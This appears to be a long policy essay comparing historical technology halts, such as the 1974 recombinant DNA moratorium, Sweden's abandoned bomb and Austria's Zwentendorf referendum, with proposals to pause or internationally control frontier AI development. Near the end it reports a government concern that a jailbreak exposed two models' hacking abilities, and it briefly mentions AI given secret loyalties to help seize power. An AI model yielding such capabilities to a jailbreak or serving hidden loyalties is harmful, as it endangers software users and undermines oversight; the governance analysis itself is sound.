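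Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan when Mertz attended a summer course, and telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

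By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to make such molecules and copy them in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and Berg chaired the committee it set up. In a letter to the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

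- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

They admitted that they were judging potential risks from few data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

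The eleven signatories had no power over other laboratories. Yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. Berg is not a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. At least one scientist, Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama, gave up work already under way. He pledged to stop experiments of the first kind and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

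The unilateralist's curse implies that the most optimistic laboratory should have gone ahead. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists several possible reasons why none did. The field was small, and the signatories included many of its most prominent members. Few companies were involved yet. Scientists feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. The signatories had also kept their list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Most of the work depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so few laboratories could have ignored its wishes for long, even though it did not enforce the pause.

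About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The five organisers stayed up on the last night to write a statement. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but the participants forced several. They agreed overwhelmingly that the pause should end and work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter that began the pause.

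An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. In July 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, which matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. A voluntary pause of seven months had become a set of rules that NIH could enforce by withholding money from anyone who broke them. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, says the restrictions did not loosen much until the end of 1978. Congress debated similar laws but passed none.

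### Who was not at Asilomar

The biologists could agree quickly partly because they left out people who might have disagreed. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that the planners sounded out Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not invite him. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Critics complained that the meeting lacked experts in public health and the environment. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part, but participants never formally discussed it.

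Berg's defence is that human genetic engineering was still far off, while the laboratory risks were immediate. That is a reasonable point, but nearly everyone who voted stood to gain from resuming the work, and Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his own worries if the experiments had been his. The public became involved afterwards, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question in 1976, as *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes. According to Grace, the council temporarily banned the research, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

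Commercial interests were already changing the field during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods, although both men had signed the call for a moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The following year, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept working with the results after discovering the mistake, but eventually destroyed them. Companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily, so the system survived commercialization. But the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make a similar agreement harder today.

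The pause also required little sacrifice, since it covered only some experiments and lasted seven months. The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace doubts that the same scientists would have closed the field indefinitely if it had looked moderately dangerous, because many of them wanted above all to get back to work. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can arrange a short, partial halt without anyone in charge, but it provides little evidence about a long one.

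### Sweden puts off the bomb

Sweden's armed forces began looking into nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the government then planned a civilian nuclear programme that could also supply plutonium for weapons if parliament ever wanted them. By 1955 the defence research agency had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium. It aimed for 100 tactical weapons.

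Until 1954, only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed whether Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them, and the Conservatives agreed with him. The governing Social Democrats were split, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who at first favoured the bomb, wanted to keep the party together. In February 1956 he persuaded the party's board to postpone a decision until 1958. Inga Thorsson, head of the party's women's federation, said her organisation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and a cabinet minister walked out of the board meeting.

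In July 1958 the Swedish government offered parliament two research programmes, one to design a weapon and the other to study protection against nuclear attack. Parliament funded the protection research, and the Liberal and Centre parties agreed that it was too early to decide on the weapon programme. But the research agency went on studying weapon designs under the heading of protection, so that Sweden could move quickly if the policy changed. In 1959 a Social Democratic committee recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s.

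Waiting helped opponents of a Swedish bomb. Churches, unions and peace groups campaigned against it, and newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on it between 1954 and 1959. Support among Swedes fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent.

The cost of the bomb divided the military. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried that it would lose a new fighter aircraft to pay for the bomb. In 1965 the commander-in-chief, Torsten Rapp, called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds. But he kept asking for them, and a request in early 1966 would have cut the time needed to build a weapon from seven years to four. According to the National Security Archive's *INR's Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016), Erlander had by then privately decided against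 the bomb and kept delaying a decision on the funds.

The American "security guarantee" to Sweden was ambiguous. In 1960 the National Security Council stated that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government this. But the Swedish military command seems to have come to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, which made the bomb easier to give up.

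The United States had more direct ways to influence Sweden. It sold enriched uranium cheaply, but only to buyers who agreed not to use it for weapons. This made American-style reactors less expensive to run than the Swedish kind, which were better suited to making bomb material. The United States also let Sweden buy and manufacture American missiles, so Swedish defence came to depend on American goodwill. When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968, it still had neither a plant to extract plutonium nor a secure supply of heavy water.

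Jonter finds it hard to imagine this outcome without Erlander's skilful management, so Sweden is not a purely collective case. But Erlander supported the bomb at first, and his divided party made him wait. He began to have doubts around 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden less safe. If he had been able to decide alone in 1955, as Vorster could in South Africa two decades later, he might have committed Sweden to a weapon before he changed his mind. He could still have reversed that decision later, since Sweden had no plutonium yet, but by then the programme would have had a budget and a staff to defend it.

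### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Austria began building its first nuclear power station in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. It cost more than 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. By June 1978 the plant was complete and had all its permits. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government wanted to open it, with the support of the unions, industry and the chamber of commerce.

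Opposition had been growing since 1975. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* reports that the conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant in 1977, and that the Social Democrats' own youth organisation proposed a referendum. Kreisky agreed to one because he expected to win it and wanted a public mandate, according to Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *Before the referendum*. The campaign group PLAGE acknowledges in *The unique features about the Austrian people’s No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the best argument for opening the plant was that Austria had already paid for it.

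During the campaign Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. The House of Austrian History says this made members of the People's Party particularly active against the plant. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of voters rejected it, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998) records that parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission on 15 December. Kreisky stayed in office, and the reactor never started.

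The referendum is weak evidence that voters are more cautious than leaders. The result was close enough that a different campaign could have reversed it, and some people were probably voting against Kreisky rather than the plant. It is better evidence that a collective decision to stop can hold. The government had spent heavily on the plant and had good reason to look for a way round the result, but parliament put it into law within six weeks, despite the tiny majority.

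### Do groups refuse and leaders stop?

One might expect parliaments, voters and scientists mainly to prevent programmes from starting, and leaders to end those already running. The table shows how far each technology had got, and compares how long the halts took to arrange with how long they lasted.

| Halt | How far it had got | Time to arrange | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American airliner, 1971 | In development, with no plane in service | 10 months after the House last approved funds | 55 years so far |
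| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some experiments under way | 13 months after scientists raised the alarm | 7 months, then strict rules |
| Swedish bomb, 1968 | Research and reactors, but no weapon | 14 years after the public debate began | 58 years so far |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Finished but never switched on | About 3 years after opponents organised | 48 years so far |

Sweden fits the expectation well, and Zwentendorf fits it loosely. The airliner and the DNA experiments don't fit, because work on them was already under way. Congress's 1992 halt to nuclear testing is an even clearer exception, since the United States had been testing for decades. Carter is an exception among leaders, because he deferred the neutron bomb before production had begun, whereas Nixon, Bush and de Klerk all gave up existing weapons.

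Whether the work needs fresh consent to continue matters more. Congress could stop the airliner and the nuclear tests because their funding depended on spending bills that had to pass every year. Sweden's researchers needed parliament's approval to build a weapon. Zwentendorf was an exception, since the plant already had its permits and voters could decide only when Kreisky let them. A programme that has its own money and needs no renewal would be much harder for a parliament to stop. Secret programmes often come close to this, as in South Africa, where parliament never had the chance to refuse the bomb.

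Leaders usually acted faster than parliaments, voters or scientists. Bush prepared his withdrawal of tactical weapons in three weeks, and Nixon renounced biological weapons six months after ordering a review. The comparison slightly overstates the leaders' advantage, because the collective halts are measured from the start of a public dispute, while the leaders' decisions are measured from when someone in government took up the question. The effects of delay also varied. Sweden built no bomb while its politicians argued, but American nuclear tests continued throughout the 1980s while the House and the Senate disagreed.

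The collective halts have lasted at least as well as those ordered by leaders. No successor could cancel them with a signature, as Reagan did with Carter's deferrals, and the attempt to revive the airliner failed because one chamber could block it. But these are well-known successes, and most of the technologies lost their appeal. Cheap alternatives to nuclear power or a lack of buyers for fast airliners would help any halt last, whoever ordered it.

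### Did these halts succeed because little was at stake?

Supporters of concentrated authority can reply that none of these technologies was part of an arms race. They might say that a parliament willing to give up an airliner still wouldn't give up a weapon that an enemy was about to have. Congress did stop the airliner when its foreign rivals, Concorde and the Tu-144, were already flying, but the country risked losing only sales and prestige.

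Sweden is a partial exception. It was a neutral country near the Soviet Union, and Swedlund wanted the bomb chiefly to use against an invasion. But Sweden was not trying to get ahead of anyone, and its officers thought that the United States would protect it. Washington also arguably supplied the missing authority, since Sweden depended on the United States for fuel and missiles, much as Britain depended on the Nevada test site in 1992. But American officials could only make a bomb harder for Sweden to pursue. Swedish politicians still had to decide to give it up, and they did so while public support was collapsing for other reasons too. Sweden was also not unusual in turning back, since most states that began nuclear weapons activity later stopped.

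The objection is fair, but it applies almost as much to leaders. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, Gorbachev resumed testing when the United States would not stop, and Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that mattered relatively little to their own forces. High stakes make restraint difficult for everyone, and there are too few cases of restraint in a close military race to tell whether a single leader is more likely than a parliament to hold back.

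Only the biologists' pause extended to foreign competitors. Concorde went into service without an American rival, and Austria's neighbours kept building reactors. The DNA moratorium had no government backing, yet scientists observed it in the United States and abroad. Researchers from a dozen other countries came to Asilomar to decide how to end it, and authorities in several of those countries later issued guidelines like NIH's.

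## Does a halt that binds every rival need one authority over them all?

Rivals have sometimes stopped together without one authority over them all. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric nuclear tests by treaty in 1963, and biologists in several countries deferred some experiments in 1974 at their colleagues' request. But both halts were partial, and the test ban survived even though France and China kept testing. A halt to the most advanced AI might have to last decades and allow no exceptions, and some critics think only a world government could enforce that. Two much older cases, from China and Japan, seem to support them.

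### One emperor, many courts

Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions from Ming China. The University of Texas at Austin's *The World in 1492* describes his armada as the largest for the next five centuries. Columbus crossed the Atlantic with three ships and about 90 men, according to Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*. Yet European voyages multiplied after the Chinese ones had stopped.

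Jared Diamond, in *How to Get Rich*, attributes the difference to China's political unity. One court faction supported the navy and another opposed it. When a new emperor sided with the opponents, his order to stop the voyages and dismantle the shipyards applied to the whole country. In a passage from *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, reproduced in the blog post *Jared Diamond* (2006), he adds that the decision became irreversible because no shipyard remained that could have shown it was wrong.

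Columbus could ask more than one ruler. By Diamond's count, he failed six times, in Italy, France, Portugal and Spain, before the Spanish king and queen agreed on the seventh attempt. If each attempt had an independent 90 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all seven would fail was only 48 per cent. Some European princes banned printing or guns for a while, but none ruled all of Europe.

Diamond regards the end of the Chinese voyages as a loss and concludes that competition between small units helps innovation. But if he is right, it should also be very hard to stop a dangerous technology in a world of many independent states.

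No emperor came to the throne in 1432, when Diamond says a new one stopped the voyages. The Hongxi emperor suspended them in 1424 and died within a year, and his son, the Xuande emperor, then sent out the seventh fleet. An emperor could therefore easily reverse his predecessor's halt. Later emperors also had their own reasons not to revive the voyages: the fleets were very expensive, and China had to defend its northern border against the Mongols.

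The emperors ruled a unified China but did not fully control the sea. The Ming government banned private overseas trade in 1371, but merchants on the south coast smuggled on a large scale until it relaxed the ban in 1567. The voyages were easier to stop because the government ran them itself. In that respect, the decision to end them was more like Nixon's decision on biological weapons than a ban on rivals. It also did not bind anyone outside China, and Portuguese ships reached the Chinese coast in the 1510s.

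### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns looks like a better example, because the shogun ruled over some 250 lords who had recently been at war with each other. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, summarises the story. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, and by 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners in a battle. After 1603 the new shogunate took control of gunmaking and allowed very little of it, partly because the samurai hated that any peasant could quickly learn to fight them with a gun. Perrin concluded that people can control technology.

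The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* reports that in 1607 the shogunate required gunmakers to move to one town and get approval for every order. It approved almost none except its own, and paid the gunmakers to stay idle. By 1673 it was ordering 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next, and these numbers fell to 35 and 250 for most of the following century.

Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's conclusion that guns disappeared. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, including lists of the guns that ordinary villagers had. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. The villagers used their guns mainly against boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops.

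Historians also dispute why gunmaking declined. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who both think that guns fell out of use because the wars had ended. Alexander Astroth partly defends Perrin, arguing that the shogunate deliberately stopped manufacture to keep guns from the lords. But the shogunate did not entirely succeed. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from the Japanese ministry MLIT, recounts that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and set up his own gun works.

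The use of guns against people did largely stop. Enomoto attributes this partly to central power. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. But lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither side would shoot at the other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them only as signals. The lords held back too, partly because they would have lost legitimacy by shooting at villagers. So the restraint was partly mutual, although the shogunate backed it and could punish people who broke it.

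The shogunate may have contributed more by keeping the peace than by controlling guns. Once the lords no longer expected to fight each other, they had less reason to want guns, and a ban on making them was easier to enforce. This supports having a common ruler, but the ruler's role is to remove the reason for an arms race, and rivals can sometimes do that in other ways. Watt doubted that much could be learned from a peaceful, closed, feudal country about controlling technology elsewhere. Japan also did not stay closed. After American warships arrived in 1853, its rulers soon decided that they needed modern guns.

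### From a pause to a world government

The modern version of the argument is about AI. Matthew Barnett sets it out in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay about pauses with no fixed end. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work would be enormously valuable. A country that developed it alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.
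2. States fail to cooperate even when they are less tempted to defect. They have repeatedly tried to get rid of tax havens, which persist because they profit from undercutting everyone else.
3. Without a world government, some country would therefore break the pause. If a country refused to accept that government, the others might have to go to war with it.
4. Training AI gets cheaper every year, so small groups would eventually be able to do what only large companies and states can do now.
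5. Enforcement would then mean watching individuals and suppressing research, and keeping that up for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state.

The fourth step depends on how fast costs fall. Barnett uses estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. The second estimate comes from image recognition and is very uncertain. If computing prices halved every two and a half years and algorithms kept improving at that rate, a training run that cost $100 million at the start of a pause would cost about $600 ten years later. This assumes that the pause slows neither trend, so the argument depends partly on whether a pause can also cover chips and algorithms.

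The third and fifth steps call for different kinds of authority, which Nick Bostrom distinguishes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that if humanity keeps drawing, it will probably find one, and would then need much stronger preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both. Policing matters most if a few people could cause the disaster with cheap materials, and governance if only states could cause it but each has a reason to go ahead. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send a constant feed to monitoring stations.

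Training the most advanced AI currently takes thousands of expensive chips, so restraining it is a problem of governance rather than policing, and will remain so unless costs fall far enough for small groups to do it. A halt among a few states and companies could therefore begin without anything like the freedom tag, Bostrom's hypothetical wearable device for monitoring everyone. Such surveillance would become necessary if costs fell that far, and it is unclear whether a halt could prevent this.

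Nora Belrose, who fears that a global pause would lead to permanent tyranny, argues against a partial one too. If only some countries pause, research may move to countries with looser rules or to illegal laboratories, and the countries that paused may be tempted to attack those that didn't. Belrose also doubts that countries would agree to a global pause, because AI would be far more useful to armies than chemical weapons, which countries have agreed to ban.

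Barnett accepts that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and would choose the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was much too weak.

### What rivals have agreed to without a ruler

Arms control shows that the third step does not always hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites several precedents for a treaty on AI. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. No higher authority could have forced the countries in either treaty to make these cuts.

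But these agreements limited weapons rather than abolishing them, and some of them broke down. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty, which lapsed two years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left and built one. The treaty survived these failures. But Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. By that standard, even one exception could make a halt fail.

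Tax havens are also an imperfect comparison, because they harm other countries more than themselves. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing whatever the others do, but this is true only if countries consider the danger to themselves small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a joint halt at 6, being the only country with advanced AI at 10, and a catastrophe at −100. If it thinks its own project has a probability *q* of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of breaking the halt is 10 − 110*q*, so it would prefer to keep the halt whenever *q* is above about 4 per cent.

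A government that believed this would cheat mainly out of fear that others were cheating. Inspections can reduce that fear, so the government would need reassurance more than an authority above it. A government that thought the danger was 1 per cent would still want to race, and only punishment could stop it. Much of the disagreement about world government is therefore about what leaders believe, or could come to believe, about the risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt.

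A shorter pause also needs less enforcement, because training has less time to become cheap. A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that a pause need not be indefinite to be worthwhile, and that people and states would almost certainly rather lift a pause than accept totalitarianism to keep it. This is a good objection to the claim that a pause leads to a police state, but not to the claim that a very long pause would need one. Barnett worries that short pauses can grow longer. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

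It is uncertain how long a limited halt could last before a rival caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might take a third country a couple of years to catch up. By these estimates, the United States could pause for a few months without foreign cooperation, but a much longer pause would require it.

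Chips give a few governments an unusual way to enforce a halt. PauseAI argues that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of the most advanced chips tightly enough to deny them to a country that refuses to cooperate. If so, a small group of suppliers could perform some of the functions of a world government, much as the Nevada test site gave Congress control over British nuclear tests. Their control isn't complete, though. Scher and colleagues include two Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC, among the main makers of AI hardware. A lasting halt would therefore probably need China's consent.

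### A halt with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would create a powerful authority without putting a single ruler over everyone. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run it day to day, but either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join and make suggestions, but only the Council could amend the agreement.

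The limits apply to how much computation developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| What a developer wants to do | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
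| Run a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Keep it in a monitored facility |
| Research ways to make general AI more capable | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below what some existing models used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much.

Stopping work under this agreement would be much easier than restarting it. Either country's inspectors could refuse a training run, but raising the limits permanently would need both countries to agree. The halt would be the status quo, so the two vetoes would protect it, just as domestic vetoes can protect a weapons programme that is already running.

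The same vetoes would make cheating harder to detect. A surprise inspection would need the consent of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own soil, whereas a common ruler could in principle order one. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and the draft includes a promise of asylum for whistleblowers. A country with credible evidence of a serious violation could take "Protective Actions", starting in most cases with sanctions and going as far as sabotage or air strikes. Between the two great powers, enforcement would ultimately rest on the threat of conflict, as it did under Cold War arms control.

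For everyone else, the Council would look much more like a world government. The draft permits military action against countries that never signed, and those countries would have no vote. PauseAI also accepts that force might be necessary in extreme cases. So these proposals replace one authority over all with a few strong states acting together. That difference matters to the United States and China, since neither would be subject to the other, but it would matter less to a small country that wanted to build its own AI.

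Proposing a research ban answers the fourth step of Barnett's argument but concedes part of the fifth. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. At that rate, less than one H100 chip could match a cluster of 16 after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers. To avoid this, governments would have to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations.

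Monitoring researchers would be intrusive, but far less so than putting a camera around every neck. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. It is hard to know whether monitoring them would be enough. Somebody outside the group might find a new method that needed few chips, and the drafters admit that a small project on ordinary computers could be very difficult to detect.

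Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think a race would concentrate power more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the think tank Forethought, supports this. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, could itself become a world government if progress were fast enough afterwards. Refusing to pause might therefore lead to the same danger, which weakens Barnett's and Belrose's objection, but only if progress is that fast and one project keeps its lead. If rivals caught up within a few months, nobody would dominate the others, and the risk of tyranny would weigh more heavily against the pause.

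Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for a deal of this kind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown, and he suggests two possible deals, one of which is the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have American development resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

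Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. As an opening move, it resembles both Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, which led to a treaty within months, and Gorbachev's moratorium, which Reagan refused to match. An important difference is that Kennedy's negotiators asked for something both sides were ready to give up. It isn't clear that either the American or the Chinese government is ready to give up AI research.

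### Would a single national project find it easier to pause?

A more modest proposal is to merge a country's AI companies into one project. Competing companies are afraid to slow down because others may overtake them, but a single project would have no domestic rival. It could also pool the country's chips to go faster and build a longer lead, which it could later use to pause. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

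A country that leads its rivals can pause for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 30. The United States could pause for up to six months without letting China get there first. If a merger of American companies brought the American date forward to 20 months, the pause could last ten. But if China then merged its own companies and brought its date forward to 26 months, the American lead would shrink back to six months, and both countries would reach the dangerous level sooner.

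Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably respond. It might also try harder to steal the American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas might slow the merged project. Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to stop, even with a longer lead. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb fits this concern, since he had no domestic competitor and went ahead because the Soviet Union might build the bomb.

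The merger would also remove outsiders who could notice wrongdoing. Rival companies have the expertise to examine each other's systems and a reason to expose problems, but a single project closely tied to the government would lack that outside scrutiny. Forethought warns that a small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps by giving the AI secret loyalties. Written safeguards might not prevent this, because the people in charge could ignore them once they were powerful enough.

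Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good. Regulation might deliver much of the benefit without a merger. For example, companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable model. Carlsmith compares this kind of regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration. PauseAI likewise opposes putting all development into a single organisation, which it considers a single point of failure.

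### What one leader's halt can show

Nixon's renunciation is evidence of how few people in Washington had to agree to end the American biological weapons programme. It is almost no evidence of whether the Soviet Union would have stopped only under an authority over both countries, because Nixon had no power over Moscow and the Soviet programme grew after he acted. The same is true of de Klerk's decision to dismantle South Africa's nuclear bombs and Mitterrand's suspension of French nuclear tests. Even if a single leader had ordered every national halt in history, it wouldn't follow that a halt by all rivals needs a single leader above them. Congress's halt to nuclear testing doesn't prove that rivals can all stop without one, since it was also a decision by one country.

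The relevant cases are those in which several rivals stopped, or promised to.

| Who was to stop | Common authority? | What they were to stop | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese merchants, from 1371 | The emperor | Private overseas trade | Poorly, with widespread smuggling |
| Japanese lords, from 1607 | The shogun | Most gunmaking | Largely, with some secret production |
| Naval powers, 1922 | None | Building more large warships than the treaty allowed | For about 14 years |
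| The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1963 | None | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes |
| The United States and the Soviet Union, 1972 | None | Biological weapons | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Molecular biologists, 1974 | None | Some DNA experiments | Yes, for the seven months intended |

These six cases show that rivals can keep a limited halt without a common authority, and that having one doesn't guarantee obedience. They are too few and too different to show how much such an authority helps. The ease of detecting violations seems to have mattered a great deal, since nuclear tests are much harder to hide than laboratory work.

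AI has something in common with both. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so foreign governments have a fair chance of finding it. Research on better algorithms is much more like work in a closed laboratory, and rivals would most need a common authority to keep that research halted for long.

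## Who can order AI developers to stop, and what happened when someone did?

No American president has ordered a company to stop training an AI model, and existing law probably would not allow it. But the government has forced a company to withdraw finished models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Companies have paused training on their own, and those pauses have lasted weeks. Forecasters estimate that the best-known pause, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

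### The June letter

Lutnick's letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and, among them, Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users.

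The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that some activity needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department doesn't publish the letters and can send them without a vote in Congress.

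The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safety controls. Press reports said that another American company had warned senior officials about it. The method supposedly gave users the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Because the government had not published its reasons, outsiders couldn't judge who was right. Some suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

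The order was also a sharp change of policy. The Trump administration had dropped its predecessor's planned export controls on AI because it considered them a burden on business, and on 2 June the president had signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI companies. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, a restriction is more convincing when it comes from a leader who usually opposes restrictions. But this applies only if the leader proposes the restriction openly, and the public had not seen this order.

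Mayer Brown raises several doubts about the letter's legal basis:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
- The department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 say that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Most customers use Claude in this way.
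- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.
- One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

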